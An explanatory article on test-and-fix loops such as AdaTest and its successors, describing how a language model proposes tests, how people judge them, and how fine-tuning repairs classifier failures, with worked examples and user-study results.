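# Test-and-fix loops: finding and repairing model failures with human judgment and tests written by a language model

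## What a test-and-fix loop is

A test-and-fix loop is a procedure for finding and repairing errors in a machine-learning model. A language model writes test inputs in an area where someone suspects a weakness. A person decides which tests are fair and what the right answer to each is, then trains the faulty model further on the tests it got wrong. Testing then starts over, because the repair may have caused new errors. The standard example is AdaTest, which *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced for models that classify, translate or continue text.

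Such models can handle thousands of sentences correctly and then fail on a very similar one. In an example from Microsoft's blog post on AdaTest, a tool built by its research division, a leading commercial translation system translated the Portuguese for "I don't recommend this dish" as "I highly recommend this dish". Anyone who sees that error recognises it at once, but errors of this kind are hard to find because they often appear only with particular phrasings, and nobody can try them all.

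### Tests, scores and topics

The *target model* is the model that someone wants to test and repair. In AdaTest's main example, it is a sentiment classifier, a program that labels sentences positive, neutral or negative. The *generator* is the language model that proposes the tests. Ribeiro and Lundberg used GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, introduced in 2020. One model could in principle fill both roles, but this example uses two.

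A *test* consists of an input and an *expectation* about the target model's output. For example, the input might be "I am a racial minority" and the expectation that the label is not negative. An expectation can also be that the model gives one exact label, or that a small change to the input makes no difference, so that "good" and "good." get the same label. For a translation system, the expectation can be that the Portuguese version of "The cake's icing" does not contain "cereja", which means cherry. For a model that writes free text, a classifier can check the output, for instance to test that the continuation of "Immigrants are" is not toxic.

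The *test failure score* is a number that is higher the more strongly the target model fails a test. For the expectation "not negative", Ribeiro and Lundberg take the probability that the classifier assigns to the negative label:

s(x) = P(negative | x)

The test fails when the classifier predicts "negative", meaning that "negative" is the most probable of the three labels. A test therefore always passes if its score is below one third and always fails if it is above one half. In between, the outcome depends on how the classifier divides the remaining probability between "neutral" and "positive". A simple pass or fail would also work as a score, but the probability lets us rank the tests that pass. A sentence that passes with 0.45 is a much better place to start looking for failures than one that passes with 0.02.

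A *topic* is a named group of tests that share a subject and an expectation. For example, /Sensitive/Immigration starts as a group of statements about immigration that the classifier should not label negative. Topics nest like folders, and the whole structure is called a *test tree*. A team can run the same tree on the next version of the model or on a different model.

AdaTest repairs the model by *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model a little further on additional examples. The classifier gets "I am an undocumented new hire" with the label "neutral", and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights until it outputs that label. How well this works depends on whether the examples exclude unintended rules. *Underspecification* means that the training data fit several different rules. If every training sentence about immigrants is neutral, the data fit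 both "a plain statement of someone's legal status is neutral" and "anything about immigration is neutral". The second rule is a *shortcut*, a rule that gives the right answers on the data seen but is not the intended one. A shortcut of this kind appeared in AdaTest's own demonstration.

### The immigration example

AdaTest has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner *testing loop*, the generator proposes tests, the target model labels them, and a person accepts or rejects them. In the outer *debugging loop*, the person fixes the target model on the failing tests and then runs the testing loop again. One pass through the debugging loop is a *round*.

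Ribeiro and Lundberg started a topic called /Sensitive with statements about various identities from an older test suite. Those statements had revealed no failures of this type in commercial classifiers. Given some of them as examples, GPT-3 wrote similar statements. AdaTest ran the new statements through Text Analytics, Microsoft's commercial classifier, and sorted them by failure score, highest first. The first batch included "I am a racial minority", which Text Analytics labelled negative.

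The person then reviewed the top of the list and removed "I am tired of being silenced", because that sentence is negative and the test wrongly expected "not negative". The valid tests went into two new subtopics, /Sensitive/Racial and /Sensitive/Immigration. The immigration subtopic held only borderline failures, so the person opened it and asked for more suggestions there. The next batch included higher-scoring failures, such as "I am an undocumented new hire". Because accepted tests serve as examples for the next batch, the suggestions can move from sentences the model handles correctly to sentences it gets badly wrong. A few more batches uncovered the same fault elsewhere, with Text Analytics labeling "I am a cancer survivor", "I am hard of hearing" and "I opened a homeless shelter once" as negative.

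Google's classifier passed every test when Ribeiro and Lundberg ran the immigration topic on it. One batch of new suggestions aimed at Google's model then turned up a failure, "I am an immigrant myself". They added what they found to the topic and moved on to Amazon's classifier, which passed the enlarged topic too. Again, one batch was enough to find failures, such as "I am a DREAMer" (a term for people who came to the United States as children without legal status). All three classifiers had the fault, but each showed it on slightly different sentences, so passing tests developed on another classifier was weak evidence that a classifier handled the subject well.

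Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired a different target model, RoBERTa-Large, an openly available language model from 2019 that they had trained to classify sentiment. It too labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. They fine-tuned it on the failing tests, mixed with the original training data to preserve its general ability, and it then passed those tests. When they ran the testing loop again, the repaired model labelled almost everything about immigration as neutral, including "I am against all deportations" and "I oppose the Muslim ban", both of which were meant to be labelled negative.

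This could happen because the tests required only that certain sentences about immigration not be labeled negative, and a model that never labels any sentence about immigration negative meets that requirement. The newly discovered failures were then added to the earlier tests with their correct labels, and the model was fine-tuned again. That version labeled both the neutral and the negative statements correctly.

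Microsoft says that whether "I oppose the Muslim ban" is a negative sentence depends on the application, and that the label makes sense if the classifier is meant to detect whether someone speaks for or against something. A company that sorts restaurant reviews might want a different label. Generating more text cannot settle this. By accepting or rejecting each test, a person in effect specifies how the model should behave.

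A good second round doesn't prove that the model is sound, either. According to Microsoft's blog post, another shortcut may still be present, although in the researchers' experience a few rounds greatly reduce the number of accidental errors. A repair can also be too narrow, so that the model handles the subtopics it was trained on but still fails on a related sentence such as "I have a work visa".

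### Who does what

AdaTest divides the work between a language model and a person according to what each does quickly. GPT-3 could produce hundreds of tests from a handful of examples, but many of them were invalid. People write tests slowly, and the quality of their tests varies a lot with their expertise and imagination, but they need only a moment to see that "I am tired of being silenced" does not belong in the list. The person therefore writes very little and reads only the top of the ranking. Ribeiro and Lundberg point out that the generator then does not have to be accurate, as long as a reasonable share of the highest-scoring tests are valid.

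The ranking has an awkward side effect, though. If the expectation of a test is wrong, a target model that answers correctly will "fail" it, possibly with a very high score. The generator's mistakes thus rise to the top of the list together with the target model's mistakes. Ribeiro and Lundberg show an instance from a topic on negation, where two suggestions with high scores stood directly below one another. One was a real failure. The other was a sentence with a plainly positive meaning, which the classifier had been right to label positive. Fine-tuning on a test like that would train an error into the model, so somebody has to look at each test before it reaches the training data. (Whether that somebody has to be human is a question that only became practical with later language models.)

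The person's other task is to sort accepted tests into topics. This gives the generator a narrower subject to work on, and Ribeiro and Lundberg found that it improved the generator's suggestions. The person can add topics along the way. In the example, nobody had planned a topic on immigration until they saw the first failures.

### Where the idea comes from

Ribeiro and Lundberg took the outer loop from software engineering. A programmer writes a unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of behaviour. When the test fails, the programmer changes the code and runs all the tests again, partly to see whether the change broke something else.

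The analogy between debugging code and fixing a model is good but incomplete. After changing ordinary code, a programmer can rerun the test that failed and learn something if it passes. But a model that has trained on a test may pass it only because of that training, so the next round needs new tests. A programmer can also usually read the changed lines and guess fairly well what they affect. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for all its inputs, and nobody can tell from the new weights for which sentences the model's output will change.

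CheckList, which Ribeiro published with Tongshuang Wu, Carlos Guestrin and Sameer Singh in 2020, had already brought unit tests to language models. Its users go through a list of capabilities that a model should have, such as handling negation, and write templates for each. A template is a sentence with slots, which software fills from lists of words to produce many tests. A person still has to imagine what might go wrong and write the templates. The CheckList paper reported that a commercial sentiment classifier had an error rate of 4 per cent on a test that included clearly positive sentences, and 0 per cent on negated positive ones. Participants in the AdaTest study later found many failures in the same classifier on the same topics. For example, it correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral, a difference in tense that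 a template author would have had little reason to test.

In another line of work, crowdworkers wrote the examples. For Adversarial NLI, a dataset that Yixin Nie and colleagues published in 2020, people wrote examples intended to make a model fail at natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They worked in rounds, and the model was updated between them. Dynabench, which Douwe Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, is a platform for collecting such adversarial examples for various tasks. This approach already has most of the parts of a test-and-fix loop, because people can see from the model's answers whether an attempt has succeeded, and the failures they collect can serve as training data. But people still had to think up and write every example. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept that crowdsourcing can repair a model once there is enough data.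 They object mainly that it depends on a lot of labour and on creativity that varies widely from person to person, and they mention in passing that a single Dynabench round can take months. Any shortcut that the first repair introduces then stays in the model until the next round ends.

Some earlier methods were fully automatic. A program can rephrase a sentence and check whether the classifier changes its answer. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it cannot detect when the classifier gives every version the same wrong label. AdaTest instead automated the writing of tests and left the judging to a person.

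The original software, a Python package called "adatest", is closer to dormant than maintained. Safety CLI's *Adatest*, a page from a service that tracks vulnerabilities in packages, lists 0.3.5 as the latest release and dates it to 18 October 2022. PyPI's *adatest 0.3.5*, the package's page in the public index of Python software, still offers that version for download. The code repository seems to have changed its name from "adatest" to "adaptive-testing". Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / microsoft / adaptive-testing issue stats*, an undated count, shows one new issue and two proposed code changes within a year, one of which the maintainers merged. The procedure does not depend on the package, however, and a competent programmer could rebuild it around a current language model.

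### Convergence, regressions and effort

The immigration example ended well after two rounds of fine-tuning, but it is a single demonstration by the people who designed the method. Whether the loop is worth running depends first on whether it converges, meaning that failures become rarer and harder to find with each round instead of moving elsewhere. Only experiments can show whether it does. Ribeiro and Lundberg compare the testing loop to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods that repeatedly propose a sample and then accept or reject it, and that are mathematically guaranteed to converge under known conditions. That guarantee doesn't extend to the debugging loop, because the target model changes with every fix and a person's judgment replaces the acceptance rule.

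The experiments also have to show how often a fix causes a *regression*, a test or topic that passed before the fix and fails after it. The testers found the failure on "I oppose the Muslim ban" because it was similar to the sentences they were repairing and already checking. They could more easily miss damage to an unrelated topic. Finally, the experiments have to measure how many tests a person must read, how many rounds the repair takes, and whether those hours achieve more than the same hours spent writing tests or labelling ordinary data.

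## Getting the language model to propose tests that fail

If you ask GPT-3 for statements about immigration, the target model will already label most of them correctly. AdaTest steers GPT-3's suggestions towards failures without retraining it, only by choosing and ordering the short list of earlier tests in its prompt. Ribeiro and Lundberg describe the procedure in enough detail for a programmer to reproduce most of it.

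### How AdaTest builds a prompt

A *prompt* is the text a language model is given to continue. AdaTest's prompt is a bare list of tests, seven by default, and GPT-3 continues it with another item of the same kind. Ribeiro and Lundberg also tried prompts that opened with instructions, but found that sparser notation worked better, because anything else in the prompt influences what the generator writes. For the same reason, AdaTest leaves out the expected output if all the tests share it, and names the topic only when it has to borrow tests from another topic. Seven examples were enough to steer GPT-3. With many more, a strong pattern among them, such as every sentence starting with "I am", would make the new tests less varied.

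AdaTest fills the seven places one at a time. It gives every test a weight, takes the test with the highest weight, recalculates the weights and takes the next. In outline, the weight is a product:

weight = (failure score + noise) × topic × skip × dissimilarity

Within a topic, the failure score counts most, since a sentence that the target model gets wrong or almost gets wrong is the best example for the language model to imitate. The topic factor is very low for tests from other topics, so they enter the prompt only when the current topic is empty or nearly empty. It is also low for tests in subtopics, because the person has already explored those and can open one to get more tests like them.

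The other terms keep the same few high-scoring tests from filling every prompt. A test that scores 0.85 is about as useful an example as one that scores 0.9, so AdaTest adds one standard deviation of random noise to each score, which reorders tests with similar scores. An early failure that scores far above everything else would still come first every time, so AdaTest also skips each test with a probability of 25 per cent by lowering its weight for that prompt.

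The dissimilarity factor keeps the prompt from being limited to one style of sentence. AdaTest computes an *embedding* of each test, a sequence of numbers representing the text so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then compares each candidate with the closest test already on the list and lowers the candidate's weight according to how similar the two are.

Here is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. It ignores noise and skipping, and it takes the dissimilarity factor to be 1 minus the similarity. Three tests have failure scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4, and AdaTest picks the first. The second test is almost a copy of it, with a similarity of 0.95, while the third has a similarity of only 0.3. Their weights are now:

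- second test: 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425
- third test: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

The third test goes on the list next, although the target model fails the second one much more strongly. Noise would sometimes change the first pick as well. If the noise has the same standard deviation as these three scores, about 0.22, the 0.85 test ranks above the 0.9 test in roughly 44 draws out of 100, and the 0.4 test ranks above it in about 6.

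Once the list is full, AdaTest reverses it so that the strongest failure comes last, right before GPT-3's output. Tony Zhao and colleagues had shown in 2021 that examples near the end of a prompt influence such models more.

GPT-3 then writes a single new test, and AdaTest repeats the request until it has many separate completions, typically 25 to 150. AdaTest requests them separately because Ribeiro and Lundberg found that the items in one long list usually converge on one subject. It also writes several prompts and divides the completions among them. Each extra prompt adds computing time, because a prompt can be processed once for all its completions, so AdaTest uses as many prompts as it can without increasing the computation by more than 50 per cent. Finally, it runs the new tests through the target model and sorts them by failure score for the person to review.

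### From a passing test to a failing one

A tester can start from a test that the target model passes with ease. In one session from Ribeiro and Lundberg's study with expert users, the tester was looking for negative sentences that Microsoft's sentiment classifier labels positive, and accepted these suggestions one after another:

| Test | Classifier's confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| "This is not good" | 0 |
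| The same complaint about a pizza, but opening with "I didn't think" | 0.28 |
| The same opening, now about Thai escargot (snails) | 0.6 |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | 0.94 |

This is *hill-climbing*, which means using the highest-scoring tests so far to obtain tests that score higher. The second sentence, at 0.28, still passes. But that score moved it towards the influential end of the next prompt, and the next sentence that the tester accepted was a real failure. The series also suggests that the classifier handles a plain "not good" but goes wrong when the negation belongs to "think".

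Ribeiro and Lundberg chose this series as an example, so it doesn't show how often a climb succeeds. A climb also requires some nearby tests to score higher than others. If the target model fails on one isolated kind of sentence and is confidently right about everything similar, all the nearby tests score close to zero and ranking them doesn't help find the failure.

### What the Markov-chain argument proves

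Ribeiro and Lundberg's passing comparison with Markov chain Monte Carlo could suggest that a patient tester will eventually see every failure in a topic. Khani and Ribeiro (2023) worked out the conditions such a result would require in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, which introduced CoDev, a successor to AdaTest.

A Markov chain is a process that moves at random from one state to the next, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Under suitable conditions, the share of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed value, wherever it started. These long-run shares are its *stationary distribution*.

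In Khani and Ribeiro's version of the loop, a state is a sentence. The user has a *concept* in mind, CoDev's term for a set of inputs with a desired behaviour, which is close to a topic. P(x) is the probability of sentence x within that concept. The generator receives x as its prompt and writes x′. If x′ belongs to the concept, it becomes the next prompt, and otherwise the loop stays at x and tries again. Khani and Ribeiro show that the loop's stationary distribution is P if:

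- the concept contains a finite number of sentences;
- the loop can get from any of them to any other, possibly through intermediate steps;
- the expected time to return to each sentence is finite (this follows from the first two conditions);
- Σₓ P(x) · T(x → x′) = P(x′) for every sentence x′ in the concept, where T(x → x′) is the probability that the loop moves from x to x′.

The equation means that if the sentences follow P before a step, they still follow P after it. This is very close to the conclusion, and Khani and Ribeiro assume it without showing that GPT-3 satisfies it.

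Suppose a topic contains only two sentences, A and B, and real users write each of them half the time. Given A, the generator moves to B with probability 0.6. Given B, it moves to A with probability 0.2. In the long run, the loop spends a quarter of its time on A and three quarters on B, which doesn't match real use. Monte Carlo methods correct this mismatch with a calculated acceptance rule, which here would reject two thirds of the moves from A to B. A person who checks only whether a sentence is a valid test has no reason to reject any of those moves.

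This hardly matters for finding failures. AdaTest deliberately picks its prompts by failure score so that it shows failures far more often than they occur in ordinary use. Khani and Ribeiro note that a weaker condition is enough to find failures eventually, namely that a path of steps with nonzero probability connects any two sentences in the concept. If the probability of moving from B to A in the example were zero, a session that started with B would never produce A. If the target model failed only on A, the tester could not distinguish it from a model with no faults.

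The probability of generating a failing test is seldom exactly zero, but getting one can take a very long time. If one completion in 10,000 is a failing test, a tester who requests ten batches of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of getting even one. Shorter prompts help somewhat, because the language model's suggestions differ more from the examples when there are only a few, but more of the suggestions will be off topic.

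There is also some evidence that failures stay hidden in practice. Khani and Ribeiro took six topics that Ribeiro and Lundberg had debugged with AdaTest until new failures became hard to find. They again used GPT-3 as the generator, but steered it by the disagreement between two models, and quickly found about five more kinds of failure in each topic. GPT-3 could evidently write those sentences, but AdaTest's way of choosing prompts had not led to them. So when a tester stops finding failures, the target model may still have some that the search missed.

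### Asking for tests in words

A tester who suspects a particular weakness can tell AdaTest about it only by writing examples. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) saw this as a flaw, because users don't know which similarity between their examples the generator will pick up, and a language model without guidance is likely to produce too narrow a range of suggestions. Their extended tool, AdaTest++, adds a text box for direct requests such as "Write sentences about friendship" and keeps AdaTest's original mechanism.

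Good requests take skill, so Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers with long experience of algorithmic harms use the text box and think aloud. The experts worked in two ways. They asked for tests on subjects where they already expected language models to do badly, such as sarcasm or religious stereotypes. And when they found a failure, they guessed at its cause and asked for tests of the guess. One expert saw the classifier label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. Rastogi and colleagues turned these habits into five templates that users can edit:

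| The user specifies | Example from the experts' sessions |
|---|---|
| A style or type of output, and a subject | Stereotypes about religion |
| A phrase or description, with an example | No explicitly positive words, as in "She navigates competing interests" |
| A sentence with a gap for the generator to fill | An employee makes every effort, but has some slight fault |
| A selection of saved tests to imitate | A few failures that might have the same cause |
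| A domain, to get a list of the kinds of test in it | Controversial topics on Reddit |

The template with a gap is useful for checking a guess because it keeps one part of the sentence fixed and varies the rest. The template that imitates saved tests uses AdaTest's old method, except that the user picks the examples, which were previously picked by failure score.

In a small study afterwards, three people tested a sentiment classifier and three tested a question-answering bot. The bot ran on GPT-3, which also wrote the suggested tests. For the classifier, each person found on average 11.6 failures with AdaTest's original mechanism and 10.1 with the first two templates in the table, but none with the gap template. For the bot, the original mechanism averaged 5 failures, the first two templates 1.3 and the gap template 6. Three people per task are too few to rank the methods, and there was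 no comparison group. Still, the gap template suited questions well. One participant used it to ask the bot for proof of well-known facts, such as that the earth is round, and the bot replied that there was no scientific proof.

Another problem with direct requests is that people ask for what they expect to find. One participant requested sentences that show bias against Mormons but never asked for unbiased sentences about them, so the results couldn't show whether merely mentioning Mormons caused the errors. The same participant felt sure there was "a goldmine in here somewhere" but couldn't find the words to ask for it. AdaTest's mechanism helps in that situation because it needs only one or two near misses.

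### Searching for images instead of writing sentences

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that finds tests for image models by searching LAION-5B, a public collection of 5 billion captioned images, instead of writing them. AdaVision uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that computes embeddings for both text and images, so that the embedding of a stop sign photograph is close to that of the words "stop sign".

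The first search uses only the embedding of the topic's name. The user marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic, and later searches also draw on the images that the user has marked. AdaVision picks up to three of them at random, each with a probability proportional to

1 − y · s

where y is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and s is the target model's confidence in its answer. An image that the model gets wrong with a confidence of 0.9 thus has a weight of 1.9, and one that it gets right with the same confidence has a weight of 0.1, so the failure is 19 times as likely to be picked. When there are no failures yet, the passes about which the model was least sure get the most weight, much as AdaTest prefers near misses.

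AdaVision then blends the embeddings of the chosen images in random proportions and moves the result some way towards the embedding of the topic's name:

q = [ sin((1 − λ)α) · q_images + sin(λα) · q_text ] / sin α

Here α is the angle between the two embeddings, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the tool searches only for images that resemble earlier failures, and at λ = 1 only for images that match the name. Values in between favour images that do both, which keeps the search on the topic while it moves towards the failures. The formula follows the arc between the two embeddings instead of the straight line, so the query keeps its length. AdaVision drops any result nearly identical to an image the user has already seen. It also trains two small classifiers on the user's labels, which takes less than a second, and uses them to put likely failures at the top and likely off-topic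 images at the bottom.

Gao and colleagues tested this method of search separately from the rest of the tool. They chose 12 broad topics, six for image classification (such as "a photo of a banana") and six for object detection (such as "a photo of a cyclist on the road"). For each topic, they counted the failures in the first 100 images from AdaVision's adaptive search and the first 100 from a search that used only the topic's name. On average, the adaptive search found clearly more. Its advantage appeared only after the first few failures, as one would expect, since it has little to guide it until then. One of the researchers labelled all the images, and all the topics were everyday objects, so the result needs confirmation elsewhere. But unlike the "This is not good" series, this comparison isolates the effect of using earlier failures to guide the search.

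A search returns existing images, so it avoids the unrealistic ones a generator might produce, but it can't find images the collection lacks. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may be unsuitable for medical or satellite images, and that CLIP's results get worse when a topic's name describes a complicated relation between several things. They mention that an image generator could replace the collection.

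### Where the first tests come from

A topic needs very few tests to start. Ribeiro and Lundberg gave participants in their expert study four passing tests per topic, and they started each topic in their repair experiments from five examples.

An existing test tree saves even that work. Ribeiro and Lundberg had already found one useful when they moved it from one sentiment classifier to another. They also adapted a few topics from the tree for Microsoft's sentiment classifier to test Google's translation system, translating English sentences into Portuguese and back. "This burger is out of the park!" came back as "This burger is out of style!" They had to change the expected results, because a translation has no sentiment label, but negation and statements about identity were good places to look for failures in both tasks. They say they easily found failures in every case they tried, including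 translation into Chinese, but they give no counts.

AdaVision reports how well topics transfer, although only between two image classifiers. Users developed 30 topics while testing ViT-H/14, a large and accurate model. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.47 per cent of new images from those topics, compared with 1.33 per cent of plain photographs of the same objects. Gao and colleagues then ran the same topics, without adapting them, on ResNet-50, an older and weaker model. It failed on 56.93 per cent of the topic images, compared with 15.7 per cent of the plain photographs. The topics were hard for both models, but the failure rate rose about 21-fold for ViT-H/14 and less than fourfold for ResNet-50. A tree borrowed from another model is therefore a good start but doesn't replace a search aimed at the new model.

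A user can also start a topic with only a name. AdaTest then fills the prompt with tests from neighbouring topics, writes each test's topic above it, and ends with the name of the empty topic, so that GPT-3 writes a test for it. GPT-3 can suggest topic names in the same way. By alternating between new names and new tests, a user can build a branch of the tree without writing a sentence. Suggestions are least accurate at the top of the tree, where GPT-3 has to suggest, in effect, something unlike all of the topics in the prompt.

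AdaVision generates topic names in two steps. It first inserts an object into prewritten prompts, such as requests for unusual varieties of the object or conditions that would make it hard to see. It then mixes the answers with earlier topics that had high failure rates and asks GPT-3 to continue the list. Of the 34 participants who used these suggestions in the user study, 24 found them helpful. The suggestions can include conditions that the tester would not have thought of, which hill-climbing within a topic cannot do.

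### Diversity and coverage since 2025

Hill-climbing tends to return to where it has already succeeded. The more recent *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this narrows the results. It describes each test by a set of features. For a car's navigation assistant, these include the kind of venue, how politely the driver speaks and whether words are missing. An evolutionary algorithm recombines the features of promising tests, and a language model turns each combination into a sentence. Trying every combination would take too long, since eight features with five values each give 390,625 tests, or more than 20 days at five seconds per test.

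Sorokin and colleagues' earlier framework rewarded tests only for failing. Its tests clustered in the regions that had failed most, so they exposed few types of failure. The new version keeps an archive of failures and also rewards a test for its distance from the nearest archived failure. It periodically replaces tests that don't fail with new ones, and one variant chooses replacements as far from the archive as possible. In more than a million tests on five systems, the version with the archive found fewer failures than the one that rewarded only failures, but it covered more types of failure on all five. The variant that chose distant replacements best balanced the number of failures with their variety.

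AdaTest has no such archive. Its dissimilarity factor compares tests only with others in the same prompt, so a suggestion that repeats last week's failure in different words ranks as high as one that reveals a new failure. A team rebuilding the loop could add a term for distance from known failures to the final ranking. This would be useful for deciding whether to release a model, which requires knowing how many different faults it has, but less useful for repairing one fault, which requires many examples of that fault.

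The earlier framework's paper, *STELLAR* (2026), reports coverage of up to 98 per cent of the failure clusters on GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model. It says that random and combinatorial testing matched this only occasionally, mainly on weaker models. But the clusters include only failures that some method has found, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of all the model's faults. *AutoTestForge* (2025) aims to cover vocabulary instead, and it checks the labels of its tests by differential testing, which compares the outputs of several systems for the same input. This can't detect an error that all the systems make on the same input.

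A team with more tests than it can run or check can use diversity to decide which come first. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, always pick the test furthest from the earlier tests that passed. They leave failed tests out of the comparison because several similar failures can help a developer see the pattern behind them. On 46 tasks for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, their best distance measure improved a standard score for finding failures early by an average of 7.24 per cent over random order. Results varied widely between tasks. The score rose from 48.3 to 82.6 out of 100 on a navigation task but fell from 49.9 to 35.6 on one set of deduction puzzles, where every other distance-based method they tried also did worse than random order.

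None of this helps if the generator writes too much of the same thing. *PRISM* (2026) summarises research which found that language models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and that different models give similar answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined one prominent paper that makes this claim. They found that much of the similarity it had measured arose because all the answers responded to the same request, although some remained after they allowed for this. They leave open whether the general claim is true, but they found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity. This supports AdaTest's use of several different prompts and AdaTest++'s direct requests.

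AdaTest asks for one test at a time, which may suit current generators less well. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the training that turns a language model into an assistant often makes its output less varied, because human raters prefer familiar text. A request for a single answer then tends to return the most typical one. The guide recommends *verbalized sampling*, in which the model lists several candidates in one answer, together with their probabilities. Ribeiro and Lundberg, however, found that GPT-3's tests were less varied when it was asked for long lists. A team that uses a newer generator can try both methods on the same topic and count how many distinct, valid failures each produces.

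## Judging the proposed tests, and how fast people find failures

After each request, AdaTest shows the tester a ranked list of about 100 suggestions. The tester accepts one by dragging it into the topic, clicking a plus sign or pressing Enter. The action is small, but it means approving an answer that the target model may later learn, and testers repeat it quickly, many times in a row.

### What the tester has to decide

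A test is valid if its expectation is right and its input could plausibly occur in use. Gao and colleagues had AdaVision's users mark an image as off-topic if it was unrealistic for the application or didn't show what they had searched for, such as a stop sign.

A valid test may belong in another topic. "I am a cancer survivor" is a good test for a sentiment classifier, but if the tester leaves it in /Sensitive/Immigration, it may become an example in the next prompt and lead the language model to write more sentences about illness. In Khani and Ribeiro's CoDev, the user explicitly decides whether each sentence belongs, rejecting those that fall outside the concept and labeling only the rest.

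Tests are easy to judge when every test in a topic has the same expectation, such as "not negative", because the tester only has to notice the exceptions. Answers to factual questions take more work to check. In the AdaTest++ study by Rastogi and colleagues, one participant found a wrong answer about the legal drinking age in Texas, and the bot also made up names of restaurants in Seattle. A tester who doesn't know these facts has to look them up or risk missing the error.

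Finally, the tester decides where the test goes, and several participants found this surprisingly hard. Some couldn't find a satisfying way to divide a full topic into subtopics and gave up. Others saw several ways and spent time choosing between them. People who tested the sentiment classifier mostly sorted their failures by subject, with subtopics such as "Catholic", while those who tested the bot mostly sorted by type of error, such as "model cannot do math". One expert whom Rastogi and colleagues had interviewed earlier wanted to sort by both, which is hard to do in a single tree.

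### What happens if an invalid test gets through

The person in the immigration example rejected "I am tired of being silenced" because the sentence is negative and the test expected "not negative". If a hurried tester accepts it, the test starts to do damage before any training. Its high failure score gets it into the next prompt, so GPT-3 will probably write more complaints. The classifier will correctly label those negative too, and they will also get high failure scores. Hill-climbing then leads towards invalid tests, and the tester seems to have found a topic full of failures. GPT-3 did suggest "I can't keep living in fear" later in the same session, again with the expectation "not negative".

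If the tester then fine-tunes the classifier on these sentences with the label "neutral", the classifier learns that complaints about being silenced or living in fear are neutral. The other training examples are neutral statements such as "I am a racial minority", so a simple rule fits them all: whatever people say about their identity or how others treat them is neutral. A classifier that follows this rule will miss complaints about discrimination. Ribeiro and Lundberg's classifier learned a similar shortcut about immigration even though its training tests were valid, and invalid tests would make such a shortcut more likely. The classifier would now pass the test, so the mistake would look like progress. Testers would find it in a later round only if someone tried a complaint and labelled it negative.

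It is unclear how often testers accept tests like this. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting failures in their expert study, but they don't report how many they removed.

### How many failures people find

Five user studies from 2022 and 2023 counted the failures that people found with AdaTest or tools based on it. One of them concerns Weaver, an addition to AdaTest that suggests subjects to test. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) introduced Weaver in *Beyond Testers' Biases*.

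| Tool | People | Testing time per person | Comparison | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTest | 10 experts | Eight tasks of 8 minutes | CheckList | About 5 times as many per minute |
| AdaTest | 24 non-experts | For each of two topics, 5 minutes without AdaTest, then 10 with it | A tool similar to Dynabench | About 10 times as many per minute |
| AdaVision | 40 with a graduate-level course in the field | Two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes | AdaVision without its adaptive features | Nearly twice as many |
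| AdaTest++ | 6 practitioners | 30 minutes | None | 0.83 per minute |
| Weaver | 20 graduate students | 25 minutes with each tool | A rebuilt version of AdaTest | The same, about 11 per session |

The experts in the AdaTest study had a background in machine learning or language processing. They tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an older OpenAI model used here to suggest the next word of a text. Each expert worked on the same topics with both AdaTest and CheckList, in random order. Ribeiro and Lundberg built a web interface for CheckList that matched AdaTest's and scored tests as people wrote them, so that a better interface could not explain the result. Experts found fewer failures with AdaTest than with CheckList in only one case, where the difference was a single test.

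The gain was therefore very consistent, although the group had only ten people and the researchers had designed AdaTest themselves. The short tasks may also have put CheckList at a disadvantage. A template takes a while to write and then produces many similar tests at once, but eight minutes left little time to use them, and Ribeiro and Lundberg didn't count near-duplicates. Rastogi and colleagues put the rates in earlier studies at 0.2 to 0.5 failures per minute for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest. Over eight minutes, that is roughly two to four failures with CheckList and five to sixteen with AdaTest.

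Much of the advantage seems to come from small variations, like the change of tense in "I really like this place". In another example, the classifier correctly labelled "I will not be coming back" as negative, but switched to positive when the sentence continued with "I am sure I can find a better place".

The non-experts came from the United States and had no background in programming or data science. Half described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. They tested Perspective API, a service that rates how toxic a comment is, and looked for acceptable political statements that it rated as toxic. In the comparison tool they had to write the statements themselves, but they saw a new score after every keystroke.

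The tenfold gain is less certain than the fivefold one, because everyone used the comparison tool first. By the time they opened AdaTest, they had already spent five minutes learning what the classifier got wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated the effect of practice from the comparison tool alone, where people found failures up to 2.5 times as fast in their second topic as in their first. By then they'd had 15 minutes of practice, ten of them with AdaTest, so this figure probably overstates what five minutes can do. If practice really did account for a factor of 2.5, AdaTest would still be about four times as fast:

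10 / 2.5 = 4

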